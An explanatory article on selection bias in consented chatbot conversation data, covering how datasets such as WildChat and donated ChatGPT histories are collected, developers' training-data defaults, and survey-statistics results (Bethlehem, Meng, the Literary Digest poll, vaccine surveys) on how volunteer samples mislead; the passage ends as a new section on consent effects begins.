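# Selection bias in opt-in conversation data used to study and train AI behavior

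## Where consented conversation data come from

Much of what researchers and AI companies know about chatbot use comes from conversations, and most of the conversations they can study come from users who agreed to share them or never switched sharing off. Selection bias is systematic error that arises when the chance of being in the data is related to what a study measures. If people who ask about their health are more likely than others to turn sharing off, a count of shared chats will underestimate how common health questions are, and collecting more chats in the same way will not fix it. Survey researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, in samples of volunteers and in polls that many people decline to answer. With chatbots, the bias also affects new models, because developers train them on the shared chats.

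In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *From asking to doing*, its account of how more than a billion people use ChatGPT, that people are more than twice as likely to have the chatbot complete a task or create something at work as outside work. The figure comes from Signals, a series of statistics that OpenAI computes from a monthly sample of messages. The sample covers only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals usually manage for themselves. In its launch report for the series, OpenAI (2026) stated that it excludes users who declare an age under 18 and users who have opted out of training. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, it also excludes deleted conversations and everything from accounts that the company has deactivated or banned. If those rules still hold, the finding describes adults with individual accounts who left the training setting on, in conversations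 they did not delete. Applying it to all ChatGPT users assumes that the missing people and conversations resemble those that remain.

A finding's target population is the full set of users or conversations it is meant to describe. Under an opt-in rule, a company or researcher uses the data only if the user takes a step to allow it. Under an opt-out rule, they use the data unless the user takes a step to forbid it. Consented data are the conversations available for study or training under either rule. The term "consented" can overstate what users agreed to under an opt-out rule, since some may never have opened the settings page.

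### The collection routes

The largest public collections come from services that offer free access to a chatbot in exchange for the logs. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered two chatbots, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, through Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Visitors needed no account, but before chatting they had to accept an agreement on the collection, use and sharing of data, and then a second confirmation message. The public release contains 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, collected from April 2023 to May 2024. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), the service was still open in 2026, with a free version of GPT-5.

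Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) offered a similar exchange on their own website, which served 25 models between April and August 2023. Users consented by accepting the site's terms of use, and the resulting dataset, *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, contains one million conversations from 210,479 IP addresses. Both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are opt-in by the definition above, but nobody could use either service without agreeing to share, so people who objected are missing from the data. Those who agreed may not be typical either. Ai2, the research institute that hosts WildChat, warns that the service mostly attracted developers and others connected to the IT sector.

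Other collections consist of conversations that users published themselves. Most chatbots let a user turn a chat into a web link, and researchers gather the links afterwards. An early set came from ShareGPT, a website for posting ChatGPT conversations, and Zhao and colleagues count 94,145 conversations in it. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude by searching the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of web pages, for addresses that matched the pattern of shared links. No researcher asks these users for their chats, which Yan and colleagues consider an advantage because people who know that researchers are watching may behave differently. This is a reasonable point, but users choose which chats to share after seeing how they turned out, and a link can be found only if it ends up somewhere the archive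 has copied. The collection is also very uneven across products, with 102,740 conversations from ChatGPT and only 946 from Claude.

In data donation, users export their chat history from a service and give it to researchers. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site for paid online piecework. The users donated 202,590 conversations, some dating back to December 2022, after a script on their own computers removed names and email addresses. Donors consent to share their whole history at once, so they can't pick their best chats one by one, but donating requires far more of them than sharing a single link.

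Recruitment rules can narrow a donated sample further. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) recruited 300 donors through Prolific, another recruitment site, and admitted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. The median donor in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study had 60 conversations, so the 100-conversation requirement would have excluded more than half of their sample.

Ratings are a smaller source of consented conversations. Chatbot Arena, part of the website that Zheng and colleagues ran, let users chat with two anonymous models side by side and vote on the answers. An early release of those votes holds 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users. Commercial chatbots instead put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and pressing one can share much more than the rating. Anthropic, which develops Claude, explains in *Is my data used for model training?*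 that when a user rates a response, it stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and may train on it. The user consents to one conversation at a time, when an answer has pleased or annoyed them.

The remaining route is the training setting in a commercial product, which surely supplies the most conversations. Developers don't publish these chats, so there is no public dataset to count. OpenAI samples 100,000 messages a month for its published statistics alone. How many users share their chats this way depends heavily on whether the setting is on or off by default.

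### Anthropic's switch from opt-in to opt-out

Until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if the user had turned the setting on. The new rule arrived on 28 August with Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Existing users saw a pop-up window that asked them to accept new terms and, in the same window, to decide whether the company could use their chats and coding sessions to improve its models. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* describes the layout: a prominent black "Accept" button, and a small switch for training that was already on. (A dark pattern is a design that steers users toward a choice they might not otherwise make.)

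Existing users could put off the decision until 8 October 2025, after which they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. New users choose when they sign up. Some early reports give earlier deadlines. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the company moved the effective date from 28 September to 8 October, which explains most of the discrepancy.

The change applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans, including the programming tool Claude Code when used from those accounts. It did not apply to Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education or the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software. The permission covered only new chats and old chats that the user resumed. Anthropic would keep those chats for five years, compared with 30 days for users who refused.

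Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, classes Anthropic's change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. That label fits better than Anthropic's description of the change as giving users a choice. Users did have to press something to continue past October, but those who pressed "Accept" and touched nothing else had agreed to training, while those who wanted to stay out had to notice a toggle and turn it off. The two rules therefore admit different people even among users with the same opinions about privacy, because opt-out keeps inattentive users whom opt-in would lose.

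### Defaults at the large developers

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines 28 documents that govern the chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It covers the policies as of May 2025, with an update on Anthropic added before publication. It concludes that all six developers appear to train on users' chats by default, a practice Anthropic adopted after its competitors.

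The evidence is weaker for Amazon than for the other companies. Its written policies do not mention AI training, so King and colleagues relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that Amazon may use interactions to improve its AI models. It is harder to establish whether users can opt out. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI offer an opt-out, but Meta provides no clear way to do so. The paper is inconsistent about Google, listing an opt-out mechanism in a table but reporting no clear way to opt out in the text. Business customers' conversations are usually excluded unless their organization opts in.

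King and colleagues recommend that developers ask for affirmative opt-in, and Stanford's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations* repeats the recommendation. This has considerable merit as privacy policy, but it would probably also leave a smaller set of chats, from users who care enough to agree.

The defaults at OpenAI and Anthropic have not changed since. According to the March 2026 version of OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. It excludes Temporary Chats, which do not appear in the user's history, and by default it also excludes business products. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, users can still choose whether their chats are used for training, and incognito chats are excluded even if they have allowed it.

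Anthropic can still use some conversations from users who opt out. According to its *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, turning the setting off excludes a user's new and stored chats from future training runs, but does not remove chats from a run that has already started. Conversations flagged by the company's safety classifiers may still be used in its safety research and internal safety models. Wheeler notes that the new terms also let Anthropic process chats that users report through the feedback buttons, even after they opt out. The chats Anthropic gets from opted-out users are therefore mostly those that its classifiers flagged or that users felt strongly enough to rate.

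### The chain of filters

Every route runs through the same sequence, and people or conversations fall away at each step:

1. Everyone who might use AI, including people who do not use it yet.
2. Users of one product. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that people who reach AI mainly through WhatsApp, a search engine or Google's Gemini do not appear in their data.
3. Users who consent. Others opt out, turn down the terms of use or ignore the invitation to donate.
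4. Conversations they keep and share. A consenting user can still delete a chat, open a temporary one, or publish a single link out of hundreds of chats.
5. Conversations that survive cleaning, in which researchers or companies remove spam, duplicates, personal details and whatever else would spoil the data.

Cleaning can remove a large share of the conversations in a dataset. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used a later, larger release of WildChat to follow individual users over time. The release identifies users only by a scrambled code for their internet address, so the researchers dropped addresses that looked like shared networks, including any with more than 161 conversations. They removed 3,099 addresses, fewer than two in a thousand, but these accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. Some of those addresses may have belonged to single, very heavy users.

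The datasets also differ in how they handle personal details. Zhao and colleagues masked names and phone numbers but kept the conversation, whereas Zheng and colleagues tried to remove any conversation that contained such details. Removing whole conversations protects people better, but it will tend to discard the chats in which they talked about their own lives.

Coverage error comes from people or products that could never have entered the data, while consent bias comes from who agrees to share and which conversations they share. For a claim about all use of OpenAI's products, the business accounts missing from Signals are a coverage problem, and the missing opted-out users are a consent problem. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* says that the series probably underrepresents business and technical use. Coverage error depends on the target population, so leaving out businesses is not an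 error if the claim is only about individual accounts. A better-worded request or a different default might bring back some of the people who refused, but it would not add conversations from products the study did not cover.

The losses at each stage compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all conversations are about code and half about health. Of the coding chats, 80% come from users who consent, 95% of those are neither deleted nor held in temporary mode, and 98% of the remainder are kept after cleaning. For the health chats, the figures are 70%, 60% and 80%. The probability that a conversation enters the dataset, called its consent propensity, is then 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.74 for code and 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.80 ≈ 0.34 for health. Health falls from 50% of real conversations to about 31% of the dataset, although the consent rates differ by only ten percentage points.

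Results also depend on whether one counts conversations or messages. Someone who asks one cooking question in one chat and sends 19 messages about a software bug in another has split their conversations evenly between the two subjects, but 95% of their messages are about software. OpenAI has used both methods. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled conversations at random, took one message from each, and reported that non-work use had grown from 53% to more than 70% of the total. Signals samples directly from all messages, so long conversations weigh more, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of the reported shares differ as a result.

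A sample of conversations also differs from a sample of users, because some people contribute far more conversations than others. Among the donors to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, the most active quarter had at least 193 conversations each and supplied at least 30% of the collection, while the least active quarter supplied at most about 2%. An average over those conversations mostly describes the heavy users. Users are hard to describe at all in WildChat because it's impossible to tell how many of its IP addresses belong to people who returned from another network. After *Adopt ≠ Adapt* cleaned the data, 2,522,330 conversations remained from 1,830,631 addresses, or about 1.4 per address.

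## Why a million volunteered conversations can mislead

Suppose that 10% of all conversations with a chatbot are emotional, meaning that users talk about their feelings or look for comfort, and that users share 30% of these chats but 60% of the others. Out of 1,000 conversations, 30 of the 100 emotional chats and 540 of the 900 others reach the dataset. Emotional chats then make up 30 of 570 conversations, or about 5.3%, so a researcher who took the data at face value would think emotional use was about half as common as it is.

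Only the ratio between the two sharing rates matters. If users shared 2% of ordinary chats and 1% of emotional ones, the result would again be 5.3%. It would still be 5.3% if they shared every ordinary chat and half of the emotional ones, even though the dataset would then contain 95% of all conversations.

### The bias of a volunteer sample

Survey statisticians have a general formula for this error. Bethlehem (2009), in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, gives it for online surveys that anyone can fill in. Each member of the target population has some probability of taking part, which for a chat is its consent propensity. Conversations with a high propensity turn up in the data more often than the rest, so the average in the data is close to a weighted average of the whole population, with each conversation counting in proportion to its propensity. Subtracting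 the true average leaves:

bias ≈ Cov(c, y) / c̄

Here c is the consent propensity, c̄ is its mean, and y is whatever the study measures. Cov(c, y) is the covariance of c and y, which is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. It is negative when conversations with high values of y are less likely to enter the data, and zero when c and y are unrelated.

In the emotional chat example, y is 1 for emotional conversations and 0 for all others. The mean propensity is 0.57. The mean of c × y is 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03, so the covariance is 0.03 − 0.57 × 0.10 = −0.027. Dividing by 0.57 gives −0.047, the drop from 10% to 5.3%.

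Bethlehem notes that the same formula holds when researchers draw a random sample and some people in it don't respond. The formula therefore applies to both opt-in and opt-out data, and the two rules differ only in the propensities they produce.

The bias can be larger when the average propensity, c̄, is low. Its maximum is the standard deviation of y (a measure of how much y varies across the population) times √(1/c̄ − 1). Surveys by Statistics Netherlands, the Dutch statistical office, had response rates of around 70%, which gives a maximum bias of 0.65 standard deviations. Bethlehem compares this with 21minuten.nl, a web survey that about 170,000 people completed in 2006. They made up 1.33% of Dutch adults, which gives a maximum of 8.61 standard deviations, about 13 times as high. These figures are upper limits, not estimates of the actual bias. For a yes-or-no question that splits the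 population evenly, 8.61 standard deviations would be an error of more than 400 percentage points, so the limit doesn't rule out any possible survey result.

Actual errors are usually far smaller. Before the 2006 Dutch election, three polls that used self-selected web panels missed the result by an average of 1.3 to 2.0 seats per party, even after the pollsters weighted the answers. A study based on face-to-face interviews with a random sample missed by an average of 0.36 seats. The samples were broadly similar in size, from 1,000 to 2,600 people, so size can't explain much of the difference.

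### Meng's identity and the effective sample size

Bethlehem's formula is an approximation, and it uses propensities that nobody can observe directly. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, replaced them with the plain fact of whether each member of the population ended up in the data. Let R be 1 for a conversation in the data and 0 for any other, and let f be the share of the population in the data. The derivation takes four steps:

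1. The average of y in the data equals the average of R × y across the whole population, divided by f.
2. Subtracting the population average of y leaves Cov(R, y) / f, which is the error.
3. A covariance equals a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Write σ for the standard deviation of y and ρ for the correlation between R and y.
4. The error is therefore ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ / f, which simplifies to:

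error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Meng's data defect correlation, ρ, is the correlation across the target population between being in the data and the quantity measured. The middle factor shrinks as the data cover more of the population, and σ is larger when conversations differ more in that quantity. The identity is exact and makes no assumption about why people share, but it requires the recorded values to be right. If software labels emotional chats as medical ones, the mislabeling adds a separate error.

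Suppose a service has 100 million conversations and users share 1 million of them, so f is 0.01. If 20% of all the conversations are about health, σ is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. With a data defect correlation of −0.005, the error is −0.005 × √99 × 0.4 ≈ −0.02. About 18% of the shared conversations are therefore about health, two percentage points less than in the full set.

A correlation of −0.005 is easier to interpret when converted back into sharing rates, as Meng does for voters. In this example, users share about 0.90% of health chats and 1.02% of the others, so health chats are about 12% less likely to enter the data, which is not negligible. The correlation is so close to zero mainly because 99% of conversations are missing, whatever their subject. For the same reason, one shouldn't compare the correlations of datasets that cover very different shares of their populations. For the emotional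 chats, ρ is −0.18 when users share 60% and 30%, but only −0.022 when they share 2% and 1%, although the estimate is equally wrong in both cases.

The effective sample size is easier to interpret. It is the size of a simple random sample, in which every conversation has the same chance of selection, that would give the same expected error (strictly, the same mean squared error). For large populations it is approximately:

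effective sample size ≈ (f / (1 − f)) × (1 / ρ²)

With f = 0.01 and ρ = −0.005, this comes to about 404. As a check, a random sample of 404 conversations has a standard error of 0.4/√404, or two percentage points. A million volunteered conversations are therefore about as useful as 400 random ones for estimating the share of health chats. The emotional-chat dataset is about as useful as 40 random conversations, whether it holds 2% of all conversations or 95%.

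Statisticians also use an older effective sample size, from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, which accounts only for the precision lost to unequal weights. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that Kish's version leaves out any remaining selection bias. The two numbers can differ greatly for the same data, so a study that reports an effective sample size should specify which one it uses.

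The −0.005 correlation comes from Meng's work on the 2016 US presidential election. He estimated it for Donald Trump's voters by comparing raw answers from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey, with the election result. He then imagined pooling all the polls from the last weeks of the campaign, which he roughly guessed might have reached 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters. With that correlation, the pooled answers would have been about as accurate as 400 random ones. The estimate describes voters answering pollsters, and there is no reason to expect the same value for chats. If users kept half of their emotional conversations to themselves, the correlation would be much stronger.

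### More conversations from the same source

Suppose a researcher analyzes a random sample of the million shared conversations in the health example. The table shows the typical result for different sample sizes, with the 95% confidence interval, the range given by the standard margin-of-error formulas. The true share is 20%.

| Conversations analyzed | Typical estimate | 95% confidence interval |
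|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18.0% | 15.6% to 20.4% |
| 10,000 | 18.0% | 17.3% to 18.8% |
| 100,000 | 18.0% | 17.8% to 18.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 18.0% | 17.9% to 18.1% |

The interval narrows as the numbers grow because random variation averages out, but the bias remains because every batch of conversations has passed through the same selection. With 1,000 conversations, the interval would include the true value about 63% of the time, well short of the nominal 95%, but it would still be wide enough to leave the reader suitably unsure. With 10,000, it would almost never include the true value. Meng calls this growing confidence in a biased estimate the Big Data Paradox.

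OpenAI's monthly sample of 100,000 messages is large enough to measure common kinds of use with little random error. A sample ten times larger would measure rare kinds more precisely, but OpenAI would still learn nothing from it about the users who opted out.

More data do help if they come from the part of the population that was missing. Meng compares a survey that invites 1% of a population and gets answers from 60% of those invited with administrative records that cover 80% of the population. The records give the more accurate average unless their data defect correlation is more than about 26 times as large as the survey's. If they covered only half of the population, that limit would fall to about 13. Because the share of the population covered matters, a million conversations out of 1.25 million are far more reassuring than a million out of 100 million.

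Even so, the people who are still missing may be the most unusual ones. Bethlehem makes this point about households without internet access. As they become fewer, they may differ more and more from the rest, and a substantial bias can remain.

Meng's identity also implies that population size matters, contrary to what most introductory courses teach about sampling. If the correlation and the share covered stay the same, so does the error in percentage points, but the standard error shrinks as the population and the sample grow. Measured in standard errors, the error is about ρ × √N, where N is the population size, or 50 in the health example.

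*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found this pattern in a poll for the 2024 US presidential election. The errors in Trump's vote share stayed within the usual two standard deviations in states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, but exceeded 10 in the states with the biggest samples, such as California and Texas. The poll wasn't necessarily further off in percentage points in California than in Vermont. California's larger sample made the standard deviation smaller, which implied more precision than the poll had.

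### The *Literary Digest* poll

The classic example of a huge but misleading sample is the *Literary Digest* poll of the 1936 US presidential election. The weekly magazine mailed about 10 million postcard ballots and got nearly 2.4 million back. It predicted that the Republican, Alf Landon, would defeat President Franklin D. Roosevelt by 54% to 41%, but Roosevelt won with 61%. The poll underestimated Roosevelt's share of the two-candidate vote by 19.6 points. By the definition above, its 2.4 million ballots were about as accurate as a random sample of six voters.

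*"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* (Lusinchi, 2012) argues that most of the poll's error arose when people decided whether to return the card. Textbooks usually blame the mailing list, which would make it a coverage error. The magazine took most of its names from telephone directories and car registrations, and during the Depression people with telephones and cars were better off than the average voter.

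Lusinchi used a Gallup poll from May 1937 that asked people how they had voted, whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had returned it. He adjusted the answers of the 764 people who remembered receiving one to match the magazine's actual response rate and result. He estimates that 56.6% of the people on the mailing list supported Roosevelt, so the *Digest* would have predicted the right winner if they had all replied. The list accounts for 5.9 points of the error, and nonresponse for the other 13.7. Nearly a third of Landon's supporters returned their ballots, compared with about a fifth of Roosevelt's.

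The exact split is uncertain. Gallup's interviewers filled quotas instead of drawing a random sample, and 64% of the people who remembered getting a ballot claimed to have returned it, when the true figure was 24%. Lusinchi had no record of how the nonrespondents would have voted at the time, so he applied the same correction to them as to the respondents. He reports that the political scientist Peverill Squire, in an earlier, rougher calculation from the same poll, attributed 11 points to the list and 7 to nonresponse. In both calculations, a full return would have pointed to Roosevelt.

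Lusinchi attributes the gap to Landon supporters' anger about the New Deal, Roosevelt's program of economic reform, and their eagerness to express it. They returned more ballots than Roosevelt's supporters among owners of cars and telephones and among people who had neither, although the difference was statistically significant only for people who owned both. If this is right, a more balanced mailing list would not have been enough, because the decision to reply depended on what the poll was measuring. The same could easily happen when chatbot users decide whether to share a chat based on what is in it.

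### The vaccine surveys

The best modern evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, because the US government kept a count against which researchers could check the surveys. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, a paper published in *Nature*, compared three online surveys that estimated how many American adults had received a first dose:

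| Survey | Recruitment | Typical size | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | Invitations to active Facebook users | 250,000 a week | 17 points too high |
| Census Household Pulse | Emails and text messages to sampled households | 75,000 a wave | 14 points too high |
| Axios-Ipsos | A standing panel recruited by mail | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points too high |

In April, the effective sample size of the Facebook survey was below 10. The Axios-Ipsos poll was far smaller than either of the others, but its confidence intervals included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Its organizers had recruited panel members by post from a list of addresses and had given tablets and internet access to those who had none.

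The official count also had problems, such as late reports from the states. Bradley and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming the count was off by 5% or 10%, and the overall findings didn't change. The surveys also worded their questions differently. Axios-Ipsos asked people whether they knew anyone who had received the vaccine, with "yes, I have" as one of the answers, while the others asked people directly whether they had received it. An effective sample size calculated from the total error therefore reflects any effect of the wording as well as who responded.

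Small surveys can be unreliable too. Bradley and colleagues looked at three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the official figure. Axios-Ipsos did better because of how it found its respondents, and a small sample of volunteered chats wouldn't have that advantage.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply in defense of the Facebook survey, accepts that the survey consistently overestimated vaccination. It argues that the survey was meant to detect changes quickly and in small areas, such as a sudden rise in symptoms in one county, and that the data defect correlation does not help in judging it for that use. This is a fair point, because if the bias stays the same from week to week, it cancels out when researchers subtract one week from the next.

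For vaccination, however, the bias grew from only a few points in January to 17 by May, so the Facebook survey exaggerated the rise as well as the level. Its comparisons between states were poor in March, when its ranking of states by vaccination rate had a correlation of just 0.31 with the official ranking, but the correlation improved to 0.78 by May.

Bradley and colleagues point out that the bias can grow even if nobody becomes more or less willing to respond, because the quantity being measured changes. Suppose the true share of emotional chats doubles from 10% to 20% while users keep sharing them half as often as other chats. Their share in the data rises from 5.3% to 11.1%, so a true increase of 10 points looks like one of about 6. The odds, meaning the number of emotional chats per ordinary chat, rise by a factor of 2.25 both in reality and in the data. A researcher can therefore measure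 the change in the odds correctly if the ratio of sharing rates has stayed the same, but not if a new default or a privacy scandal has changed it.

### Why a low sharing rate does not prove a large bias

Data from a small fraction of users can still be accurate, because the covariance in Bethlehem's formula can be zero at any sharing rate. If users shared 1% of their health chats and 1% of all other chats, the proportion of health chats in the data would be right apart from random variation. But in the dataset with 95% of all conversations, the proportion of emotional chats was wrong by almost half.

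Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva tested this in practice in *The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias* (2008). They pooled 59 studies that had some way to estimate the bias, such as administrative records covering both the people who took part and those who refused. Response rates predicted bias poorly, and the bias varied more between questions in the same survey than between surveys. *An empirical examination of the relationship between nonresponse rate and nonresponse bias* also starts from the premise that bias depends on how willingness to respond relates to the variable being measured, and that a low response rate alone need not mean a large bias.

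These findings may not hold for chatbot data, because Groves and Peytcheva studied conventional surveys, whose response rates were far higher than the share of all chatbot conversations in any public dataset. Bethlehem's upper limit on bias is also much higher when few people take part. A low sharing rate is a good reason to look for bias, but it isn't enough to determine the bias's size or direction.

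Researchers also have to work out the bias separately for each question. Take the emotional-chat dataset again, and assume that sharing depends only on whether a chat is emotional. If 20% of both emotional and ordinary chats are in Spanish, then 20% of the shared chats will be too. But if people hold 40% of emotional chats at night and only 20% of ordinary ones, the true share of night-time chats is 22%, while the data show 21.1%. So the same dataset can be wrong by almost half about emotional use, slightly wrong about the time of day and right about language. The errors in the 2024 election poll were also uneven, though less so. Measured in standard deviations, they were smaller and less frequent for Kamala Harris than for Trump.

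Bradley and colleagues draw a stricter conclusion. They argue that once a survey is clearly biased on one question, it is no longer a representative sample, and researchers who want to use it for another question must give a separate reason to trust it. This is compatible with what Groves and Peytcheva found, and it seems the right rule for chat data. If a dataset is wrong about emotional chats, its figures on coding may still be right, but researchers can no longer assume that they are.

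Finding such a reason is difficult because the data defect correlation can't be calculated from the shared conversations alone. They all have R = 1, so the calculation also requires information about conversations that weren't shared. Meng had an election result, and Bradley and colleagues had a government count of vaccine doses. Researchers outside the AI companies have no comparable count of what people do in the chats they keep private, so they have to rely on evidence about who agrees to share and what those people hold back.

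## Who agrees to share, and what they hold back

Most studies of shared chats describe only the people who agreed to share. *Bowling with ChatGPT* required participants to donate their conversations and surveyed them only afterward, so it has no answers from anyone who refused. A better design surveys everyone before asking for their chats.

### Donors and non-donors on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, used this design with 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service where people talk with characters such as romantic partners, fictional heroes and mentors. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, paid them $4 for the survey and offered another $20 for chat histories. To donate, users had to install a browser extension, export their conversations and upload the files, and 237 of them (21%) did.

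To find out how donors differed from non-donors, Zhang and colleagues ran a logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic relates to the odds of donating while the others stay fixed. There were 237 donors and 894 non-donors, so the overall odds of donating were about 0.27. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds are multiplied when that characteristic rises by one unit.

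| Characteristic | Coefficient | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being single | 0.40 | 1.49 | 1.09 to 2.05 |
| Self-disclosure to chatbots | 0.38 | 1.46 | 1.22 to 1.77 |
| Time since joining (tenure) | 0.25 | 1.28 | 1.09 to 1.52 |
| Companionship as main purpose | −0.02 | 0.98 | 0.60 to 1.55 |
| Well-being | −0.19 | 0.83 | 0.73 to 0.93 |
| Intensity of use | −0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 to 0.68 |

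Self-disclosure measures how comfortable people say they are telling chatbots about their thoughts, feelings and experiences. Intensity combines the time they spend on the service, the number of chatbots they confide in and how attached they feel. For a user with a 21% chance of donating, one more unit of self-disclosure raises the chance to about 28%, and one more unit of intensity lowers it to about 13%. The regression table doesn't give the size of a unit on each scale, so we can't tell from the coefficients which characteristic matters most.

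One sentence in the supplement describes donors as having *higher* interaction intensity, which contradicts the regression table and its caption. This is probably a mistake. A plain comparison of averages could differ from the regression, because intensive users may also be more open with chatbots, but the sentence refers readers to the regression.

These results only partly support the common worry that donated data leaves out private conversations. The people who confided most in chatbots were more likely to donate, so the donated chats may overstate how much users in general confide. Users sought emotional or social support in 80.3% of the donated conversations, but the figure for all 1,131 people could well be lower. The most intensive users, however, were underrepresented. This matters a great deal to the study because, in the survey answers, the link between using chatbots mainly for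 companionship and lower well-being was stronger among intensive users.

Companionship itself made no detectable difference to whether people donated their chats, but the interval is wide enough to include a substantial effect in either direction. Zhang and colleagues statistically corrected for the differences between donors and non-donors when they analyzed the chats.

The non-donors in this comparison were also volunteers, who had joined a paid research site and completed a survey about their chatbot use before declining to share their chats. People who would never join such a site are missing from both groups, and they may differ from the donors more than the non-donors did.

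### Willingness and success in other donation studies

Researchers have used data donation for longer with social media and phone data than with chatbots, and their studies give a better idea of where people drop out. Keusch, Struminskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Data Donation as a Method to Measure Physical Activity in Older Adults*, asked Dutch adults aged 50 and over for activity data from their phones and also collected figures from earlier projects:

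| Data requested | People in the study | Willing or consented | Donated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook data, Germany | 913 | 79% | 38% |
| Instagram data, Dutch adolescents | 388 | 38% | 26% |
| Apple Health data, Germany | 1,020 | 37% | 9% |
| Samsung Health data, Germany | 1,020 | 42% | 3% |
| Phone activity data, Dutch adults 50+ | 2,086 | 29% | 12% |

In the comparison of the two German health apps, Samsung owners were slightly more willing to donate their data than iPhone owners, but only 6% of those who consented managed to do so, compared with 25% of the iPhone owners who consented. Samsung's export process was probably harder to complete than Apple's, since attitudes to privacy can hardly explain such a large difference among people who had already consented. Zhang and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their sample, because people with good digital skills find it easier to install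 an extension and handle its files.

Keusch and colleagues could describe the non-donors well because they used a panel that a research institute had recruited by random sampling from the Dutch population register. Compared with the whole sample, donors reported better health, fewer limitations, fewer difficulties with everyday tasks and more physical activity. The last difference is the most damaging, because the donated data were supposed to measure physical activity. Health researchers call this pattern healthy volunteer bias. On Character.AI, by contrast, donors had lower well-being, so the direction of the bias in one kind of donated data is a poor guide to its direction in another.

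The evidence on how much people use a service is also mixed. In the German study, Facebook donors and non-donors reported using the site about equally often. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) asked 767 people who had already donated their ChatGPT histories to donate records of their paid work on Prolific as well. They wanted to measure how often workers had used ChatGPT to answer research studies, which some workers might prefer to hide. Those who declined used ChatGPT about as much per day as those who agreed. This is only mildly reassuring, because people who use ChatGPT heavily don't necessarily use it on paid studies, and everyone in the comparison had already been willing to donate chats once. Character.AI is the exception, perhaps because its intensity scale measures attachment as well as time.

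Findings on political leaning also conflict. Keusch and colleagues cite a German project in which left-leaning people were more likely to donate social media data. But *How Representative Are Data Donations?* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a conference talk by Ernesto de León, describes a Dutch study in which donors leaned less to the left than the panel they came from. The study invited about 4,600 members of a random-sample panel, and 500 donated data. The donors were also older and more educated than the panel as a whole, with better digital skills, more trust in science and somewhat different personalities.

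De León mainly wanted to know whether such differences distort the relationships between variables, for example between someone's characteristics and how much news they read online. Most relationships were similar among donors and in the full panel, although some changed direction. Bruns reports the conclusion that data donation is more defensible than researchers had assumed. That may be right for studies of relationships, but the finding gives much less support to an estimate of the percentage of chats that are about health, because a percentage can be badly off even when every relationship holds.

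The Character.AI study shows that correlations can also differ between survey answers and donated chats. More intensive use was associated with higher well-being in the survey answers, but not in the model that used donated chats. Companionship use was associated with lower well-being in both. The models measured companionship differently, so selection is only one possible reason that the association with intensive use disappeared.

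*Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (2025) tested whether stated willingness to share data predicts actual sharing by inviting people to a real donation study nine months after they had answered questions about hypothetical ones. The correlation (η) between stated willingness and donation was 0.28, so willingness accounted for only about 8% of the variation in who donated. Willingness was more strongly associated with attitudes, while actual donation was more closely linked to demographic characteristics. Researchers who use a survey of privacy attitudes to work out who is missing could therefore identify the wrong groups.

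People share conversations far more readily when it takes almost no effort. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design*, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) had Swiss residents question a chatbot about upcoming ballot initiatives, then asked whether they would donate the anonymized conversation to train an open-source model. Of 205 participants, 91.7% agreed. They didn't have to export anything, and many of those who explained their choice wanted to support research or democracy. But they had written the chat during a study, about a public subject, so the result probably doesn't extend to two years of private ChatGPT history.

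### How asking for consent can change behavior

A request for consent can affect what people do as well as who ends up in the data. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In*, set out to separate three possible effects:

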